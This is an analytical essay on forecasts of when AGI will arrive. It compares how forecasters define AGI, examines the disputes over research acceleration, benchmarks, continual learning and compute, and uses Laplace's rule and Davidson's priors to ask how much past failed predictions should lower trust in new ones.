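Some forecasters don't say what they mean by AGI. In October 2026 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody can score this prediction, because the report doesn't define AGI and gives no reason beyond the speed of recent progress. Benaich's predictions are usually easier to check. A year earlier he had predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales, and he marked this as a miss although agents had begun to shop.

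The table shows the latest forecast from each group. The years are 50% dates except in the first two rows.

| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | None |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Nobody deliberately slows development |
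| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, a pronoun test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | General robotic abilities, and passing as human for two hours | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
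| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 | The same |
| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labour | December 2024 | Machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | None |

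The AI Impacts answers are two years old. The LEAP panel answered about six months before METR reported on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their minds since then. Their dates also include the time needed to persuade more than half the panel that AGI exists. The target is slightly unclear because a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article refers to beating "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

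LEAP's experts give late dates for AGI, but they evidently think AI could transform society without meeting their definition of it. They gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, yet on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Suppose in 2028 a company builds a system that does all the desk work of a researcher in any field as well as the best human experts. It can't do physical tasks, nobody has trained it for other office jobs, and it costs forty times as much as a human researcher.

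| Definition | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AGI (99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks) | Yes, since price doesn't matter |
| AI Futures' superhuman AI researcher | Only if a company would still prefer it to the best human researchers at that price |
| AI Futures' AGI | No, unless it can do other office work too |
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Not until someone shows that it can pass all four tests |
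| Metaculus's general AI | No, because it can't control a robot |
| LEAP's AGI | No, because it costs too much and covers too few occupations |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No, because it costs too much and can't do physical work |
| *State of AI Report*'s AGI | Nobody can tell |

Two newspapers could disagree in 2028 about whether AGI had arrived, and both could be right. But some of these differences might last only a few years. If the system's price halved every year, it would reach LEAP's limit in 2031, and the company could train the system for other office jobs in the meantime.

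Differing definitions can't easily explain the gap between the AI Futures and LEAP forecasts. In the AI Futures forecasts, Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The median LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance that AI will meet a lower standard, beating a 90th-percentile professional, by 2039. LEAP's price limit makes its target harder in one respect, but is unlikely to add more than a decade to the forecast.

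The AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI in 2042, eight years before the LEAP experts expect AGI, even though HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two surveys asked different people. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published AI papers, while LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers. But Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

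### Why did Metaculus's date move later?

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median date for weakly general AI moved sixteen months further into the future, while AI systems were improving quickly on almost every measure. The table uses copies of the Metaculus site, two from Longterm Wiki and the rest from Metaculus.

| Date of copy | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
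| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | — |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | — |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | — | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

From October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for the harder target moved eight months earlier, while the date for the easier one moved ten months later. A loss of confidence in AI doesn't explain this, since it should have moved both dates later.

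The passage of time alone could explain the delay. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability before January 2026, 50% before April 2027 and 75% before June 2030. If they spread it evenly between those dates, about 36% lay before late July 2026. When that period passed without a qualifying system, they had to rescale the remaining 64%, as Marta did. The new median would be where the old curve reached 68%, in July 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier than that, so the forecasters may even have become more optimistic. (Some may instead believe that an existing system already qualifies, because the question resolves to the date when a company first described the system, even if judges accept it later.)

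The question remains open despite AI's rapid improvement because of its resolution criteria. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four required tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schema test, GPT-4 with passing the SAT and GPT-4.5 with passing a version of the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

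Mollick's count is generous. It relies on three systems, but the question requires a single one, though a newer model could presumably do what those three did. A model trained on much of the internet has probably also seen more SAT exams than the question allows.

The conversation test is harder to settle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to expose the machine. Judges in past Loebner contests even asked the chatbots Winograd questions. The contest no longer runs, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous". In October 2025, forecasters expected the first success in a long, informed and adversarial Turing test in May 2029, according to a copy on Metaculus. If the Loebner criterion is equally strict, that forecast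 implies that weakly general AI will arrive no earlier than that date.

No company has much reason to teach its best model *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. Developers could settle the question by credibly stating that their system meets all four criteria, but they would gain little from doing so. The Metaculus page does not help explain the shift either. In October 2025, its list of "top key factors" included whether an AI would enrol at an arts university in Vienna. The forecast date for weakly general AI now depends so much on whether anybody runs these tests that it is a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

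### Does faster AI research compound?

The most important disagreement for short timelines is about AI's contribution to AI research. METR's evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. People disagree about whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups, because each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

Suppose one doubling of AI ability takes a year, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling also needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the second takes

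12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months,

and later ones are shorter still, so five doublings take 40 months. If each needs 1.8 times as much research instead, the second takes 14.4 months and five take 89. AI helps researchers equally in both cases, but progress accelerates in one and slows down in the other.

People who expect compounding can point out that cautious forecasts of the speed-up have been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL. METR also warned that its own estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further, Infobae reports.

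Sceptics reply that people still direct the research and that experiments take time however fast the programmers are. They also distrust employees' own estimates, such as the 12-fold gain in productivity reported at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was twice what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each whether they could use AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the trial is weak evidence about the current speed-up, but it is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold estimate.

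This disagreement alone can move a forecast by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less before that point. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier again.

METR could test the compounding argument by repeating its measurement at the end of 2027. If Anthropic were then improving its models at four times the old pace, the feedback would look strong. If the pace were still only twice the old one despite much better AI, that would suggest new discoveries are getting harder about as quickly as AI improves. The *State of AI Report* offers another test, predicting that within a year an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models when both have the same time and computing power.

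### Does success on benchmarks carry over to untidy work?

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. Real work often has neither, and people disagree about how much this matters.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP forecasts, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. These dates already look late. METR's best estimate in May 2026 was that the best model could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate. Eight hours was 1.4 doublings away, so the best model would get there by early 2027 whether task length doubles every four months or every seven. Yet the experts put AGI about twenty years after the eight-hour milestone. They must think that an AI that can do such tasks reliably would still be far from able to do every office job.

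History gives them some support. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Naam's figures from Google and OpenAI show much shorter horizons on employees' own tasks than on METR's, which suggests that a gap between test performance and practical usefulness remains.

The best evidence on the other side is customer spending. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by late summer, according to Lee, who cautions that the companies supplied the figures. Customers probably wouldn't have increased their spending so quickly if AI were good only at tests. But we can't tell from revenue whether AI does whole jobs or helps people with parts of them, which have very different implications for AGI.

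Success rates on real tasks would be more informative. If the length of tasks that AI completes reliably inside companies began to double every four months, as it does on METR's tasks, the LEAP experts would have little reason to expect such a long wait. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest rethinking long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. If benchmark scores keep rising for another two years while success on employees' tasks barely improves, the sceptics will have the better case.

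### Do present methods lack something essential?

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers considered this unlikely or very unlikely, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). (The article's headline, which concerns Daniel Kokotajlo, was already out of date when it appeared.) The survey predates most of the progress described above, and it doesn't show how long researchers think it would take to find any missing ideas.

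The most often mentioned gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. Developers usually fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can read notes about earlier work, but it doesn't acquire skills from them the way an employee does.

Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of a firm's tasks every month. A new employee fails at 30% in the first month and reduces that rate by a quarter each month. The system is more reliable until the fifth month, when the employee's failure rate falls to 9.5%. Benchmarks resemble the first month because they test a model that has no experience of the workplace.

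Others argue that developers may not need a new idea, or may find one soon. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress and expected all of them to continue through 2028, as they have so far: initial training on large datasets, further training by trial and error, more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. Better note-taking by models and frequent retraining could also substitute for continual learning, much as writing lets people use knowledge they haven't memorised. If a breakthrough is necessary, AI systems that already help with research may help researchers reach it sooner.

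The *State of AI Report* also contains a good test of this. Benaich predicts that after a month of real work, an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks without its developer replacing the model. If that happened in many jobs, continual learning would no longer look like a serious obstacle. Lee warns that companies measure failure differently, so an outsider would need to test the same agent on comparable tasks before and after the month. If agents are still as error-prone after a year in a job as in their first week, the case for a missing ingredient will be much stronger.

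### Will computing power, energy or a deliberate slowdown hold AI back?

Better algorithms account for a factor of about three in the twelvefold yearly growth of effective computation. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a gain that now takes one year would take

log(12) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.3 years.

The slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms. Crox's estimates of data-centre costs make such a slowdown plausible in the 2030s. Shortages of electricity or chips could cause it sooner.

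There is less reason to expect a shortage to determine whether the forecasts for 2027 come true, since METR tentatively found no such bottleneck at Anthropic. Longer timelines would look more likely if chips sat idle for lack of electricity, or if several companies postponed large training runs because they couldn't get enough computing power. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year through 2028, forecasters with short timelines would have one less obstacle to account for.

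A deliberate slowdown could come sooner. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR, which was examining Anthropic at the time, found no slowdown there. KSL notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a strong reason to keep improving its products.

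Agreements that outsiders could verify, with limits on training runs or on the use of AI in research, would be better evidence of a slowdown than more statements of support. The AI Futures forecast excludes the possibility of a slowdown, so readers have to adjust for it before comparing the forecast with LEAP's or Metaculus's. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent AGI before 2028, the forecast's probability of 35% to 65% falls to between 25% and 46%.

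## How much should past failures lower trust in a new forecast?

The record of past forecasts gives some support to the view that nobody should put much trust in AI forecasters, but almost none to the view that AGI must be far away because they say it is near. Both views are versions of a common argument, which dismisses all current AGI forecasts, whatever their definition, because people have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s and every date that has passed was wrong. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts partly because he had met this argument.

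### False alarms

Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. He then hears a panel of experts say that it will. Suppose also that such experts predict this 70% of the time, whether or not AGI is that close.

In 1,000 situations like Ben's, AGI would be near in 200. The experts would say "soon" in 140 of those and in 560 of the other 800, or 700 times in all. AGI would therefore be near in 20% of the cases where they say "soon" (140 of 700), which is the same probability Ben gave it before he heard them.

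The panel's opinion gives Ben no information about how likely AGI is, so he should keep his 20% estimate. He would be wrong to conclude from the experts' poor record that AGI is far away.

The answer changes if the experts raise fewer false alarms. The table still uses Ben's 20% and the assumption that experts say "soon" 70% of the time when AGI is near.

| How often experts say "soon" when AGI is not near | Chance that AGI is near once they have said it |
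|---|---|
| 90% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 35% | 33% |
| 14% | 56% |
| 7% | 71% |

"Soon" counts against AGI only in the top row, where the experts say it more often when they are wrong than when they are right. That could happen if, for example, researchers became secretive as they got close, but a long list of failed predictions doesn't show that it does happen.

The list of past failures can't show how much to lower trust in a new forecast. AGI hasn't arrived, so we know what experts say when it is more than ten years away, but not what they say when it is near. The record can therefore give only a false-alarm rate, which is how often experts predict that AGI is near when it isn't.

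Even that rate depends on whose forecasts are counted. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27% of researchers expected human-level AI within twenty years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed it even as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier mistakes. The researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey put HLMI 45 years away. So for most of this period, most of the field was not predicting that human-level AI was near, although some futurists were.

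A changed forecast is more informative than a repeated one. Someone who said in 2016 that AGI was fifty years away and now says ten has probably seen something that changed their mind, while someone who said ten both times may have learned nothing in between.

### Seventy years without success

Researchers have tried and failed to build AGI for seventy years. One can estimate the probability that they will succeed from that fact alone, without considering the failed forecasts.

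The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible at first. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

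For AGI, every year so far has been a failure, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). Counting from the Dartmouth conference in 1956 gives *n* = 70 and a chance of 1 in 72. The chance falls slightly with each further failure, so over ten years it is

1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 ≈ 12%.

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. These probabilities are implausibly high given how long ambitious research usually takes. The rule is also sensitive to the trivial choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

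Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his method the chance for the next year, after *n* failures, is

1 / (*N* + *n*),

and the chance over the next ten years is 10 / (*N* + *n* + 9). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300. After seventy failed years, this gives a chance of 1 in 370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten.

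| Chance of AGI in the first year | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

How much past failures should lower an estimate depends by far the most on the initial guess. The date from which failures are counted matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, but hardly at all for someone who initially thought AGI would be very hard. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she expected rain on half of all days, she should lower her estimate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12. If she expected it on one day in fifty, she should lower it only to 1 in 60, because she expected ten dry days anyway.

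How much past failures should lower a forecast depends largely on the starting estimate. Under Laplace's rule, seventy failed years cut the ten-year chance of AGI from 91% to 12%. If the chance in the first year is instead set at Davidson's 1 in 300, they cut it only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Someone who gives AGI a very low chance because of past failures must therefore be assuming that, as of 1956, it would probably take centuries, and the failures since then can't have lowered their estimate much.

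Anyone who follows Laplace's rule, or Davidson's simple version of it, will postpone their median date by two years for every year that passes, as I. J. Good did.

### Choosing when to start and what to count

Davidson considered counting failures only from 2000 because he estimated that a billion dollars could first buy a computer as fast as the brain around then. On this view, earlier researchers had no real chance of building AGI, so we learn little from their failures.

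The count of failures could also start much earlier, since people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failed attempt gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 0.2%, whatever the initial guess. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 modern years.

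Davidson also tried measuring attempts at AGI by research effort instead of years. If each doubling of the computing power in the largest training run counts as one attempt, his figures give about 59 attempts between 1956 and 2020, a little less than one a year. Since then, computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year, which is at least two doublings, so each recent year counts as more than two average earlier years. His estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15% when he counted the growth of computing power, and to 8% when he counted the growth in the number of researchers.

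In 2021, Davidson combined all three, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The spending assumption in his cautious scenario already looks too low. It had the largest training run costing $100 million in 2036, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that researchers later measured, spending passed $100 million in about 2024.

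The method leaves out most of what people argue about. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956 who is told each year only how much effort went into AI and whether AGI exists. That person couldn't tell whether computers still struggle at draughts or can prove new theorems. They also wouldn't know that today's systems still fall short of AGI, which is a reason to think AGI is less likely next year than the formula implies.

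The formula also treats every attempt as equally promising. If AGI requires several discoveries in a fixed order, success was nearly impossible in the first decade and should have become more likely later. Davidson tested such a model and found that after a few decades, its yearly probability of AGI was within a factor of two of his simpler model's. A person in isolation doesn't know how many of the discoveries researchers have already made, and only one may remain.

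### Which past cases are relevant?

Davidson had to get his 1 in 300 from somewhere, and he got it by comparing AGI with other undertakings. Such a collection of past cases is called a reference class. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because a list of successes omits the projects that failed. (Taken literally, 75 years from 1956 would be 2031.)

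Davidson's other comparisons gave somewhat different answers. If history contains two changes as great as the one AGI would bring, the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of solving a typical famous conjecture in a given year. Davidson had the best data for the conjectures but thought they resembled AGI least. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

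The choice matters even more when someone uses the errors in old forecasts to correct a new one. Suppose an expert said in 2026 that AGI was ten years away. The table scales those ten years by the error in one earlier forecast from each of three fields.

| Earlier forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Corrected date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon in 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 2066 |
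| Conference experts in 2014: level 4 vehicles on American motorways | 6 years | 11 years | About 2044 |
| Hypermind forecasters in 2021: AI scores about 50% on the MATH benchmark | Almost 4 years | Less than 1 year | 2028 or 2029 |

All three corrections use real errors, but their results differ by almost forty years. Other forecasts from the same fields would give different factors.

None of these cases resembles a modern AGI forecast in every important way. Simon and his colleagues were aiming at the same goal but had no trend to extend. The lorry forecasters had to account for dangerous machinery and the difficulty of proving it safe. Benchmark forecasts are about the kind of AI that might lead to AGI, but their targets are much narrower and usually only a few years away.

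It makes sense to use each track record only for the part of a forecast that it resembles. Someone predicting a test score in 2028 should consider how often recent guesses have been too low, while past predictions about lorry drivers are more relevant to a forecast of job losses. No track record closely matches a forecast of AGI itself.

Armstrong and colleagues note that people who group cases seldom justify the grouping. They suggest asking whether the supposed pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently. They apply this test to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treats larger brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions from which one can estimate the date of the next. A different climate, or less coal in Europe, could easily have shifted some of these revolutions by centuries, so the pattern looks fragile. Moore's law, the steady growth in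 the number of components on a chip, depends less on a few particular events.

The claim that AI always disappoints does badly on this test. There was only one big wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI, between 1956 and 1973, because the 1980s boom was mostly about expert systems. If a few prominent people had been more cautious in their talks and articles, there would be hardly any pattern to cite.

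### How often do long-range technology forecasts come true?

One way to avoid choosing among these fields is to look at technology forecasts in general. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports a study he commissioned from the research company Arb. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded the ones it found.

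The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and omits those that Arb found ambiguous. Predictions counted as "difficult" if they went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 6% (1 of 17) |

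A hit rate near 50% on specific predictions about the distant future is better than random guessing would achieve, because most such predictions are false. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read passages from books. He also wrongly expected television in transparent cubes that slowly turned so that viewers could watch a ballet from every side.

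The grades are open to dispute. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Heinlein said in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that Arb had marked Heinlein's prediction wrong.

The blogger Dan Luu was much harsher. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded those whose predictions were clear enough. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu's 7% for Kurzweil comes from the same list of predictions that an article had cited when it credited him with 86%. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's 1999 book gave him a score between the two. A hit rate evidently depends as much on the grader and the choice of statements as on the forecaster.

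The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's comparison. He reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. This is a good way to be right, but someone who uses it will never predict a major change until it is already likely.

Luu thinks that accurate forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. His best examples are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who foresaw how important the web browser would become. But Luu picked these people from memory because he already knew they had done well, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. The first AI researchers also made wrong forecasts, even though they understood their programs better than anyone.

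### Were the forecasters ignorant or overconfident?

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. A 2002 retrospective judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had implied 90% to 95% confidence, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks past futurists were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

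A forecaster who states 90% every time and is right 45% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The same predictions made at 45% confidence would have scored about 0.25. So a reader who finds that a forecaster is overconfident should lower the stated probability, but has no reason to lower it to zero.

Karnofsky also argues that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's, because they draw on surveys, thousands of hours of research and training in calibration. This is plausible, though he helped run the organisation that paid for much of that research. More effort doesn't guarantee a better forecast, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress showed.

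Academic studies have not settled how accurate long-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for large studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, it is unclear whether a chess computer would fulfil a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Forecasters seldom stated their confidence, and often nobody planned to check the results. It is also hard to tell a skilful forecast from an easy one without a simple method for comparison, such as extending the existing trend. Two further retrospectives found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but nobody can tell which is better without knowing how hard the questions were.

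Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in the study declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. Few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005, though people often cite the study to show that experts do no better than chance beyond five years.

It is also uncertain whether calculation predicts better than judgement. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predictions from models are better than those from expert judgement, but largely from research in other fields and a few famous AI cases. Muehlhauser found very few studies that could show why one method had done better than another. In the 2022 tournament, however, simple trend rules matched or beat the individual forecasters, which is some evidence in favour of calculation for short-term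 forecasts.

People may also be better at some kinds of prediction than others. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become technically possible, but often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social effects. This is one reader's impression of many old predictions, not a count. The pattern fits the forecasts for driverless lorries well, but not those for recent AI benchmarks, which were mostly reached earlier than predicted.

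### Is 2026 different from 1965?

The best reason to discount the early failures is that today's forecasters have evidence that Simon and Minsky lacked. In 1965 nobody had a scale for measuring progress towards general ability. METR now measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and how quickly that length is growing, and outsiders can catch a bad extrapolation within months. The field's best forecast was based on the closest early equivalent, the ratings of chess programs.

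Current systems are also far more general than DENDRAL or the early chess programs. Anyone can ask the same chatbot for a translation, a legal summary and a computer program. These systems cope with ambiguous sentences, which Dreyfus considered a basic obstacle for the programs of his day.

But the early optimists pointed to working systems too. Simon told his audience in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In 1967 Minsky supported his forecast with a list that could also describe AI in 2026: machines could play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with expressions in ordinary language.

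The inventor Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974 and that general intelligence seemed close. A few years later the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. In 1982 *Fortune* used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a simple program work and concluding that a useful thinking machine will follow.

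Forecasts based on measured trends can also be wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the real annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was not accelerating. METR's measurements are much more careful, but a forecaster who uses them still has to assume that the trend will continue and that it leads to AGI.

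The reply shows that impressive machines don't prove AGI is near, but they may still be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more likely such machines are to exist if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off. By Bayes's rule, we multiply the prior odds that AGI is less than ten years away by that ratio. Davidson's 2.6% corresponds to odds of 10 to 369. If the ratio is 10, the odds become 100 to 369, or a probability of 21%.

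| How many times likelier today's AI is if AGI is near | Starting from Davidson's 2.6% | Starting from Laplace's 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 21% | 58% |
| 30 | 45% | 81% |

Adding this evidence is legitimate because Davidson deliberately left it out of his starting figure. The ratio for the draughts programs of the 1960s should have been close to 1, since such programs turned out to be possible more than half a century before AGI. The ratio for today's systems should probably be higher, but nobody can measure it, and people who disagree about AGI will choose different values.

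The past failures have a much smaller effect. Ignoring all seventy years without success would raise the 21% only to 25%. Anyone dismissing the current forecasts therefore needs to argue that systems like today's could easily exist decades before AGI, as the draughts programs did.
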